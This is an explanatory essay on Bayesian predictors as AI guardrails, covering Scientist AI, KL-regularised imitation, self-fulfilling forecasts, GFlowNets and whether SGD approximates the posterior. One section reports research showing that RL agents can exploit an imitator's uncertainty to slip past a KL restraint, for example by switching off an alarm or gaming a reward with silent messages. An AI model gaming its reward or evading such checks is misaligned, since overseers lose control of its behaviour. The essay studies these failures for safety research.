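The safety of an exact Bayesian predictor depends on labeling the data correctly. The scheme proposed by Bengio and colleagues treats direct measurements as facts. If somebody has tampered with a pressure gauge and the dataset records as fact that the pressure was normal, an exact predictor will be certain of something false. Recording only what the gauge showed would be safer. Bengio and colleagues expect labeling errors, and recommend checking the data and having the system withhold answers when it is too uncertain.

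A harder problem is that nobody directly observes whether most disputed claims are true. The variable called "nobody was injured" might instead represent what a very careful investigator would conclude, and the two would differ only when the investigator would be fooled. Bengio and colleagues write that the wider pattern of evidence has to settle what a statement means, because its wording cannot. They regard it as an empirical question whether this will work in areas with few direct measurements, and they say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

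### When an agent exploits the uncertainty

Developers of language models use predictions of human behavior to restrain agents. When they train a model with reinforcement learning, they add a penalty for its KL divergence from the base model, which has only learned to predict what people write. If the base model gives an action almost no probability, an agent that often takes that action receives a large penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail when the base model is an exact Bayesian imitator of a trusted person.

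Suppose a plant operator would never switch off the alarm, and an imitator is trained on his behaviour over thousands of ordinary days but no fire drills. At the first drill, the imitator assigns a 1 per cent probability to him switching off the alarm. This is a very good forecast, with an expected excess log loss of only 0.01 nats. An agent that is certain to switch off the alarm at that drill has an infinite KL divergence from the operator, who would never do so, but a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator. If the agent is allowed a total divergence of 5 nats from the imitator, it can therefore be certain to switch off the alarm at that drill.

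The imitator's 1 per cent estimate may be reasonable, given its data. But it is a mistake to let an agent take an action just because the imitator is unsure whether a person would take it.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations that have never occurred before. In any such situation, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) stays fairly close to the imitator while getting almost the highest possible reward, as estimated by the imitator's own model of the world. The policy's total divergence from the imitator over the whole period considered, in bits, is at most about the length of a program that specifies the agent's goal, the new situation, and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. The bound also includes a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

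The proof uses theories like theory C. For every theory of how the operator behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until the new situation arises, then predicts that he will single-mindedly pursue the agent's goal. If the change takes 30 bits to describe, the second theory has at least 2^(−30) times the prior of the first. Earlier data can't change this ratio, because both theories predict that data equally well. The imitator must therefore keep at least 2^(−30) of its weight on a sudden switch to the agent's goal, so an agent that makes the switch incurs a one-time penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

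More training data helps very little. It can make new situations more complex to describe, because the simple ones have already happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

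This is consistent with the limit on a Bayesian predictor's total log loss, because that limit applies to data that the trusted person generates. The agent generates its own data and can seek out situations where the imitator is least sure.

### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and served as the agent's base model. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process.

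The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply from the student, which the scoring program rated as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the rest. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agent was only moderately successful. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time.

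A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people would not show. It doesn't test the theorem, because Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator. It also doesn't show whether the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the argument requires. Silence probably earned the most reward here, but it would be simple under any scoring system.

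Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which uses the same set of plausible theories as the cautious guardrail and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one theory puts the probability that the operator will leave the alarm on at 1, and another puts it at 0.9. The imitator gives 0.9 to leaving it on and 0 to switching it off, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true theory is in the set, an agent that stays close to this imitator must stay at least as close to the real operator. The probability of asking for help also shrinks over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over an unlimited future is finite.

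Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large model. The method also needs people available to help, and staying close to human behavior could prevent an agent from finding solutions that no human would think of.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Suppose an influential predictor publishes the probability of a run. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. Otherwise, they panic and the probability is 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore both be correct once published.

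Both forecasts have an expected log loss of 0.325, so accuracy is no reason to choose the lower one. If panic instead made a run 99 per cent likely, a published forecast of 0.99 would have an expected loss of only 0.056, because the outcome would be easier to predict. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore get a better score for causing the run.

Bengio and colleagues respond to this in two ways. They train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never adjust it based on what happens after it publishes a forecast, so training does not reward it for making the world more predictable. They also treat publication as an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside. The predictor separately estimates how likely a run is if we publish 0.1 and how likely it is if we publish 0.9. Each probability has a single value that does not depend on which forecast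 people eventually publish.

Those answers require knowledge of cause and effect, which past records may not supply, as with the valve and the tank pressure. Past bank runs may have followed high forecasts because the forecasts caused panic, or because forecasters could see that the banks were weak. The predicted effect of publishing a high forecast for a sound bank may therefore depend heavily on the prior.

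Even perfect knowledge of the effects doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues propose that ordinary code around the predictor choose among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer outcome. In the bank example, the code would publish 0.1.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, because publishing any forecast makes it wrong. Suppose a forecast of at least 0.5 prompts the government to guarantee deposits, which lowers the probability of a bank run from 0.9 to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 0.5, with an error of 0.4. A forecast of 0.49 would have an error of 0.41 but would not prompt the guarantee, so a 0.01 difference in error would determine whether the probability of a run is 0.1 or 0.9.

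Publishing a forecast of 0.1 to prevent a bank run is a decision about what should happen, the kind of decision the predictor was designed not to make. Moving the decision into readable code makes it easier to check, but people still have to decide whose interests the rules should protect. If the run happens anyway, the depositors who trusted the lower forecast may be the last to get their money out.

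## Why can the average not be computed exactly, and how is it approximated?

Real systems can compute the posterior exactly only for small problems. The button example has three theories and the slot-machine experiment had 1,024, so a computer can add up every term. Realistic sets of theories are far larger. Ten variables have more than 4 × 10^18 possible causal structures, each a different way to draw arrows from causes to effects without creating a loop.

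Each theory can also require a large sum of its own. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a theory of the weather may directly give the probability that the grass is wet if it rains. But someone who sees wet grass and asks whether it has rained must also consider snow, sleet and sprinklers, even though the question is only about rain.

Suppose rain has a probability of 0.2, a sprinkler runs with a probability of 0.1 regardless of the weather, and either one always wets the grass. There are four combinations of rain and sprinkler. The three that wet the grass have a total probability of 0.28, and the two that include rain have a total of 0.20, so if the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. Thirty facts give about a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, which is more than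 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

We can sometimes compute the sum quickly. If 30 facts form a chain where each depends only on the one before, we can sum them out one at a time, with little more than a hundred multiplications. The difficulty therefore depends on how the facts are connected as well as how many there are.

### What is proved about the difficulty

Most of the results concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main theorems. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked for every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions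 are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a Bayesian network. The puzzle, called satisfiability or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The network contains a fair coin toss for each variable, a fact for each condition in the formula, and a final fact that is true only if all the conditions hold. For the formula "(a or b) and (c or not a)", four of the eight possible choices work, so the final fact has a probability of 0.5. The probability would be zero only if no choice worked, so anyone who can compute it can solve the puzzle.

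Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. Suppose a method can estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4. We use it to estimate the probability that a is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the formula has a solution, an estimate of 0.5 or more means the real probability is at least 0.1, so a is true in some solution. An estimate below 0.5 means the real probability is below 0.9, so a is false in some solution. We fix a accordingly and repeat the step for b, then c. If the final set of values doesn't satisfy the formula, the formula has no solution. Even a method with errors as large as 0.4 could therefore solve every such puzzle.

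Under standard assumptions, random sampling does not avoid this barrier. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that approximating the probability to within a given percentage is as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle, which researchers believe is much harder than finding one.

These theorems concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method works for every network, but one may still work for the networks that people care about. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that their hardness result requires networks that allow probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomized algorithm for networks without such extremes. According to Huggins, the algorithm works if changing a variable's causes can change the probability of any of its values only by a limited factor. Logical conditions violate this requirement,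 because changing one input can make an impossible outcome certain.

Inference is therefore easier when events involve real chance and can be harder when they follow strict rules. Computer programs and safety interlocks follow strict rules, so a predictor of harm may well meet hard cases. But strict rules don't always make inference hard. Theories A and C are deterministic, and their predictions take no effort to compute.

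### A result that lost its support

Chains are easy because they have low treewidth, a measure of how far a diagram is from a branching tree. The standard exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unlimited treewidth in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The hypothesis is that solving SAT puzzles with n variables and three variables per condition takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some c above 1.

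The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that runs faster than it allows, and Anthropic published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the number of steps for OpenAI's algorithm as about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent, which grows more slowly than 2 to the power n because the exponent grows more slowly than n.

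The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues is still valid, but it depends on a condition that doesn't hold, so it no longer rules anything out. Its conclusion may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form if a conjecture from 1990 is true, although its table of examples doesn't include the treewidth theorem.

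The refutation makes no practical difference to Bayesian inference. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby do not depend on the hypothesis, and neither does the fast algorithm for networks of low treewidth.

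### Moving from theory to theory

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, replaces the sum over theories with a random walk among them. In a simple version, a program starts at any theory and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new theory has a higher product of prior and likelihood, the program moves there. If the product is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays. In the long run, the share of steps it spends at each theory approaches that theory's posterior. The program never needs the marginal likelihood, because this divisor is the same for both theories and cancels in the ratio.

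For the button, the program would accept a proposed move from A to C with probability 0.05/0.60, or one in 12, and would always accept a move from C to A. It would therefore spend 12 times as many steps at A as at C, which matches their posterior odds.

The program can take very long to move between good theories when the ones in between are improbable. In the chemical plant example, opening the valve may lower the pressure, or a controller may open the valve because the pressure is low. Suppose there are 100 records, with the valve open and the pressure low in exactly half of them and neither in the rest, and the program can add or remove only one arrow at a time. To switch explanations, it has to remove the arrow between valve and pressure before it can add the opposite one. But with no arrow, the perfect match in the records would be a coincidence, and the data would be 2^100 times less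 probable. The program would typically need around 10^30 steps to get from one explanation to the other.

Until then, it would treat the explanation it started from as certain. If that was the one where the valve lowers the pressure, it would predict that opening the valve will work, although the other explanation deserves half the weight. The run would not reveal the mistake, because a program stuck at one explanation gives the same output as a program that has found the only one. Adding a step that reverses an arrow would solve this problem, but a designer has to know in advance which jumps the program will need. Bengio and colleagues reject MCMC for Scientist AI partly because of this difficulty, which they say can make the method very slow and inaccurate.

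### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces the random walk with optimization. We choose a family of distributions that are easy to work with and adjust one of them, q, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence from q to the posterior:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(theory) × log( q(theory) / (prior × likelihood) ) + log P(D)

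The last term doesn't depend on q, so we can ignore it and minimize the rest. We can estimate the rest by sampling theories from q, which is easy by design.

This measure penalizes q heavily for giving weight to theories with low posterior probability, but only lightly for leaving out probable ones. Suppose ten theories are arranged in a row, and q must spread its probability evenly over a run of neighboring theories. The first and last theories each have a posterior probability of almost 0.5, and each of the eight in between has one in a million. Covering only the first theory gives a divergence of 0.69. Including both probable theories requires covering all ten, which gives 8.9, so the best choice is to cover one probable theory and leave out the other.

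The divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to q, would be infinite for the narrow choice and 1.6 for the wide one. But estimating it requires samples from the posterior, which are what we were trying to get.

Omitting a theory with a modest posterior adds even less error under the training objective, but it can still remove most of the predicted risk. If q omits theory C and divides its weight between A and B in proportion to their posteriors, the KL divergence is only 0.075, but the predicted risk of a fourth press falls from 0.10 to 0.034.

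### Training once instead of computing every time

MCMC and ordinary variational inference start again for each new problem, whereas amortised inference does most of the computation during training. In Bengio's proposal, one network generates theories and another, called the inference machine, answers questions. To train the inference machine, a computer can draw a theory from the first network and simulate events under it. For example, it might simulate a day's weather, show the inference machine only that the grass is wet, and score its predicted probability of rain by log loss. The inference machine minimises its expected loss by giving the averaged answer, as with the records of 10,000 buttons. Transformers trained on synthetic tasks learn in a similar way.

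After training, the network can answer a question in a single quick pass. For a difficult question, the system can spend longer and generate explanations before answering. Bengio and colleagues compare this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which improved on its network's initial output by searching through possible moves.

The network that generates theories is harder to train because nobody can supply examples drawn from the posterior. We can only calculate or estimate a given theory's prior times its likelihood.

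### Building theories with a GFlowNet

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns from such scores, which are called rewards. It builds an object step by step, for example by adding arrows to a causal graph. It trains until the probability of finishing with each object is proportional to that object's reward. For a theory, the reward is the prior times the likelihood. A reinforcement learner that maximized the same reward would build the theory with the highest reward every time.

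*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares the process to water flowing through pipes. Water enters at a single point and divides at every junction, and the amount leaving each outlet should equal the reward there.

The button needs only two junctions. At the first, the network chooses between "never harmful", which gives theory A, and "sometimes harmful". If it chooses the latter, it then chooses between "by chance", which gives B, and "on the fourth press", which gives C. Let q be the probability of building a given theory, found by multiplying the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. Let Z be one more adjustable number, the network's estimate of the total reward. When there is only one way to build each theory, the trajectory-balance loss is

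loss = ( log( Z × q(theory) / (prior × likelihood) ) )²

During training, the network builds a theory, computes this loss, and adjusts Z and the probabilities of its choices to reduce the loss. The table compares an untrained network with a perfectly trained one. The untrained network starts with Z = 1 and makes each choice with probability one half, while the perfectly trained network has Z = 0.69375.

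| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Untrained: probability | Untrained: loss | Trained: probability | Trained: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always safe | 0.60000 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.865 | 0 |
| B: harm half the time | 0.04375 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 0.063 | 0 |
| C: harm on the fourth press | 0.05000 | 0.25 | 2.59 | 0.072 | 0 |

The trained network samples "sometimes harmful" with probability 0.135, and then "on the fourth press" with probability 0.533. The product, 0.072, is the posterior probability of C.

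It is easy to see why zero loss gives the posterior. If the loss is zero for every theory, then

Z × q(theory) = prior × likelihood

for every theory. Now add up both sides over all the theories. The probabilities q add up to 1, so the left side is Z, and the right side is the marginal likelihood P(D). Dividing by Z gives q(theory) = prior × likelihood / P(D), which is Bayes' rule. The network has learned the marginal likelihood without anyone carrying out the sum.

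Often there are several ways to build the same theory. A causal graph with three arrows can come from six different orders of adding them. If each order had a probability proportional to the full reward, the network would build this graph six times too often compared with a graph that has only one arrow. The general loss corrects for this by multiplying the reward by a backward probability, which is the share of the reward assigned to each order:

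loss = ( log( Z × P(steps) / (prior × likelihood × P(steps backward from the theory)) ) )²

If the six orders share the reward equally, each accounts for one sixth of it. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that once the shares are fixed, the loss has a unique minimum, and the model at that minimum samples from the target distribution.

Earlier losses compared the flow into and out of each intermediate stage. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that with these losses, a mistake found at the end takes many updates to influence the first choices, especially when the construction has many steps. The trajectory balance loss scores the whole construction at once. In tests on artificial grids, molecules and sequences, Whitammer and colleagues found that it sped up training and could handle much longer constructions.

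Bengio and colleagues cite work by Deleu and others in 2022 and 2023 that used such methods to sample causal models approximately from the posterior. In 2024, Hu and others fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective, treating the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as the hidden object to sample. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2025 researchers had tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI systems to generate. They wrote that researchers had yet to show how to scale the methods further. Generating a theory that covers chemistry, computer security and human behavior would be a very different task from generating a graph of a few variables.

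### Is computation the only limit?

A network that imitates human answers eventually runs short of answers to train on. Bengio and colleagues argue that their approach avoids this because a computer can keep generating practice cases, so scaling is "only limited by computation, not by data". Their example is again Go, whose rules fit on a page but whose perfect play is infeasible to compute. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules.

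The claim is right about how close a network can come to the exact posterior predictive, but wrong if it means that computation alone can make the predictions true. In Go, the rules are known, whereas a predictor of harm has to infer them. Even unlimited computing power would not help it tell A from C after three safe presses.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the system needs enough real data to identify the leading theories. They expect this to take much less data than learning the answers directly, because a few well-chosen experiments can reveal a short physical law. Their expectation seems plausible where people can run such experiments.

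More training may not be enough to approximate the posterior well. The NP-hardness results imply that, if the usual assumptions hold, no feasible amount of training will suffice for some problems. The likelihoods in the loss are also often estimates, and if they are wrong, longer training brings the network closer to the wrong posterior.

Bengio and colleagues call the errors left by limited training "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce them. They suggest estimating a range around each predicted probability of harm and having the guardrail apply a stricter threshold when the range is wide. This could help when the network has some details of a theory slightly wrong, but it is much less likely to help when the network has never generated the theory at all.

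### Theories the network never finds

Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The person can measure the height of any place they visit and guess from the terrain where other mountains might be. But they can't be sure of finding them all without going everywhere.

The guarantee for trajectory balance has the same weakness. It requires the loss to be zero for every theory, and training can ensure this only if every way of building a theory has some chance of being sampled. In practice, that chance may be so small that training never samples some theories. If an untrained network builds theory C once in a million attempts on average, a million attempts at that rate have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

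Suppose the network has found A and B but never C. It can reach zero loss on both by setting Z to 0.64375, building A with probability 0.932 and B with probability 0.068. Every theory it generates then has zero loss, so nothing in the training record shows that C is missing. But the averaged risk of the fourth press is 0.034, a third of the correct figure.

The cautious guardrail can fail even more badly. With α = 0.07, the plausible set contained A and C, and the limit on the risk was 1. Without C, theory B's weight of 0.068 is just too low for it to be included, so the set contains only A and the limit falls to 0. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 don't cover this case, because a theory that the network never generates effectively has a prior of zero.

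Training a GFlowNet only on theories it builds itself makes this worse. Whitammer and colleagues prove that such training is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence, the same kind that lets variational inference miss a good theory with little penalty. They usually make the network's choices more random during training so it explores more widely.

The loss can also score theories from any other source, so training could include the theories in the scientific literature that Bengio wants the AI to have. But the literature won't describe a new failure in a machine that nobody has built before.

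Another option would be to search specifically for dangerous theories by multiplying the reward by the harm each theory predicts. In the button example, a network trained on this reward would build C about 70 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent. But the network would have to build C at least once, or get it from somewhere else, before it could learn to build it more often.

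## Does ordinary training already sample from the Bayesian posterior over network weights?

A GFlowNet needs a special training objective to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Some researchers argue that ordinary training already comes close to doing this when the theories are settings of a network's weights. Training the same network many times from different random starting weights produces many different solutions, and these researchers claim that each solution appears about as often as its posterior probability would suggest.

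Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a random batch of training examples.

### Counting where training ends

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability. The prior is the distribution that supplies the random weights, and the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit to the training labels and 0 for anything else. In principle, we could estimate the posterior probability by drawing weights from the prior, discarding every draw that gets a training label wrong, and counting how often the function appears among the rest.

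To make functions countable, they identified each one by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images and was tested on 100 others. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data perfectly.

To estimate the SGD probabilities, they trained a million networks, stopped each one when it first classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each result occurred. Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the distribution over functions produced by random weights approaches a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula if the labels are treated as numbers and the loss is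 squared error.

The average posterior probability of the 10^30 functions is 10^−30. But the same few dozen functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of SGD's probability and 99.96 per cent of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for convolutional and recurrent networks.

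With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate at that batch size lowered it to 2.14 per cent. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so these differences must come from the training method.

The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still had 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the optimizer's. They explain this by the volume of weight space that each function occupies. If one function's region is 10^20 times as large as another's, training is far more likely to reach it, whatever route the weights take. Random labels make the regions more equal in size, so the route matters more.

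Mingard and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the Gaussian-process estimate. It is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it needs a further approximation for cross-entropy loss, which may be why the match was looser with that loss. They also cite a 2020 study in which Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled from networks of finite width and found larger differences between Bayesian and ordinary training.

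The comparison also leaves out much of what matters for safety. It records only which label each network chose, so it can't show whether the network's confidence was right. The networks were tested only on images from the same source as the training images. Although a factor of ten is tiny compared with 10^30, it is large for a risk estimate. In the button example, dividing the weight of theory C by ten would lower the predicted risk of a fourth press from 0.10 to 0.04.

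### Can the noise in training do the sampling?

Another line of work tries to derive the resemblance from the randomness of the batches. If the learning rate stays constant, SGD gets near a minimum and then keeps jittering around it, because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) calculates the conditions under which this jitter has the same spread as the posterior.

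The case of a single weight shows the idea. Let N be the number of training examples, S the batch size, ε the learning rate, a the curvature of the average loss at its minimum, and b² the variance of the gradient from one example to another. The two variances are

SGD: ε b² / (2 S a)

posterior: 1 / (N a)

SGD's variance equals the posterior's when the learning rate is ε = 2S / (N b²). At twice that learning rate, SGD's variance is twice the posterior's, so SGD samples from a tempered posterior that is too spread out.

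With many weights, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so no single learning rate gives the right spread in all of them. Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix would produce exact posterior samples. But that matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic. These assumptions are plausible only after training has settled near one minimum. The time needed to move to another minimum can grow exponentially with the height of the loss barrier between them. The theory therefore describes how the weights spread around one minimum, but doesn't determine how often training ends near each minimum.

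Smith and Le propose that the noise also affects where training ends, by pushing the weights out of narrow minima and toward broad ones, which have a larger Occam factor. They measure the noise by the learning rate times the number of training examples, divided by the batch size. If some amount of noise is best, the best batch size should be proportional to both the learning rate and the size of the training set. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the best batch size rose with the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and with the size of the training set above about 20,000 images. They caution that the noise from batches varies in strength by direction, unlike the noise that Bayesian samplers add.

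Other evidence suggests that noise is not the main cause of the resemblance to the posterior. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs at the first perfect fit, probably long before the noise could bring the weights to a steady state. In their experiments, larger batches gave better results with squared error but worse results with cross-entropy. They also point out that gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no batch noise, generalizes nearly as well as SGD.

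In the more recent *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) account for regions of weight space that training can't reach. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable settings, the local steady state is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions are accessible. Training could therefore never find a theory with a high posterior if it lies in an inaccessible region.

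### Why random weights favor simple functions

If volume in weight space largely determines where training ends, then the prior, which comes from the network's architecture, has a large influence on what the network learns. Consider a single artificial neuron with seven on-or-off inputs, which outputs 1 if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than zero, and otherwise outputs 0. If all seven weights are negative, it outputs 0 for all 128 possible inputs. When each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens once in 128 times. A function picked at random from all 2^128 functions of seven such inputs would output 0 for every input only about three times in 10^39.

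A general argument from information theory points the same way. Suppose one function appears whenever 10 particular bits of a random string have the right values, and another needs 30 bits to be right. Random strings will produce the first function about a million times as often. For many systems that turn random settings into outputs, the probability of an output f has a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

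where K(f) is an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe f, and a and b depend on the system. The bound only says that complex functions can't be probable. A system that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it too, so experiments have to establish whether networks actually favor simple functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on all 2^128 functions of seven on-or-off inputs. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 outputs. In a ten-layer network with random weights, a function's probability fell by roughly half for each extra bit of complexity. Because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, random weights produced functions of each complexity level about equally often.

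They then weakened this bias without changing the architecture, by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and predicted the outputs for the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Multiplying the prior by an estimated likelihood also predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found.

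The experiment varied the prior directly, so it is better evidence for the prior's role than a correlation would be, though the networks were tiny.

The bias resembles the length prior that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, except that the network's architecture, rather than a language someone chose, determines which functions count as short. A pattern that is easy to state in words may therefore be complex for a network.

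### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes this preference in networks with many equally good settings of the weights. It uses the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For a large number n of training examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

F ≈ n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

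L is the average log loss at the solution. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, and the multiplicity m, a whole number, makes a smaller correction. The posterior puts more probability on regions with lower free energy. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so every parameter adds to the penalty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is lower than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface instead of a single point.

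A model with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, shows the difference. If the excess loss is a² + b², only a = b = 0 is optimal, and about 0.008 per cent of the possible settings have an excess loss below 0.0001. If the excess loss is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, and 5.6 per cent of settings fall below that threshold, about 700 times as many. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

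When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior increasingly favors the one with the lower λ as the amount of data grows. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) shows this for solutions that represent computer programs. When the losses differ, which solution the posterior favors depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example but a λ that is higher by 10. With 10,000 examples, the better fit raises that solution's log posterior by 10 nats, but the higher λ lowers it by 92, so the posterior strongly favors the simpler solution. Above about 117,000 examples, it favors the solution with the lower loss. A posterior can therefore switch abruptly from one way of solving a task to another as data accumulate.

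These results describe the exact posterior, and *Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) explains why the theory doesn't carry over directly. Singular learning theory describes what happens as the dataset grows, and uses the loss averaged over the population of possible data. SGD trains on one fixed dataset, and mathematicians usually analyze it by letting the learning rate shrink. Knowing which solutions have high posterior probability is therefore not yet a reliable guide to what a large transformer will learn.

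### One draw is still one theory

Even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, a single trained network would not give the averaged prediction. If training produced each button theory with its posterior probability, about 86 per cent of the networks would learn theory A and predict no risk from a fourth press, 6 per cent would learn B and predict a risk of 0.5, and 7 per cent would learn C and predict certain harm. None would predict the averaged risk of 0.10.

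If the true theory also follows the posterior, forecasting from a single draw instead of averaging raises the expected squared error on the fourth press from 0.093 to 0.170. The expected log loss of a single draw is infinite, because it sometimes gives a probability of zero to something that happens.

Real posterior samples show the same pattern. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found test images for which successive samples alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and near 0. The average over such samples can be well calibrated even though nearly every sample is overconfident.

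The obvious remedy is to train several networks from different starting points and average their predictions, a method called a deep ensemble. If each network is a draw from the posterior, this is a standard way to estimate the average, but it takes many draws to include theories with low posterior probability. Ten networks would have a 47 per cent chance of missing theory C. For a theory with a posterior of 0.001, even fifty networks would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

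### What the weight posterior predicts

The claim that training approximates the posterior is reassuring only if the posterior predicts well. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether it does using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC. HMC treats the current weights as a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It uses the slope to simulate a long path and proposes its endpoint as the next sample, so it travels much further than a random walk would.

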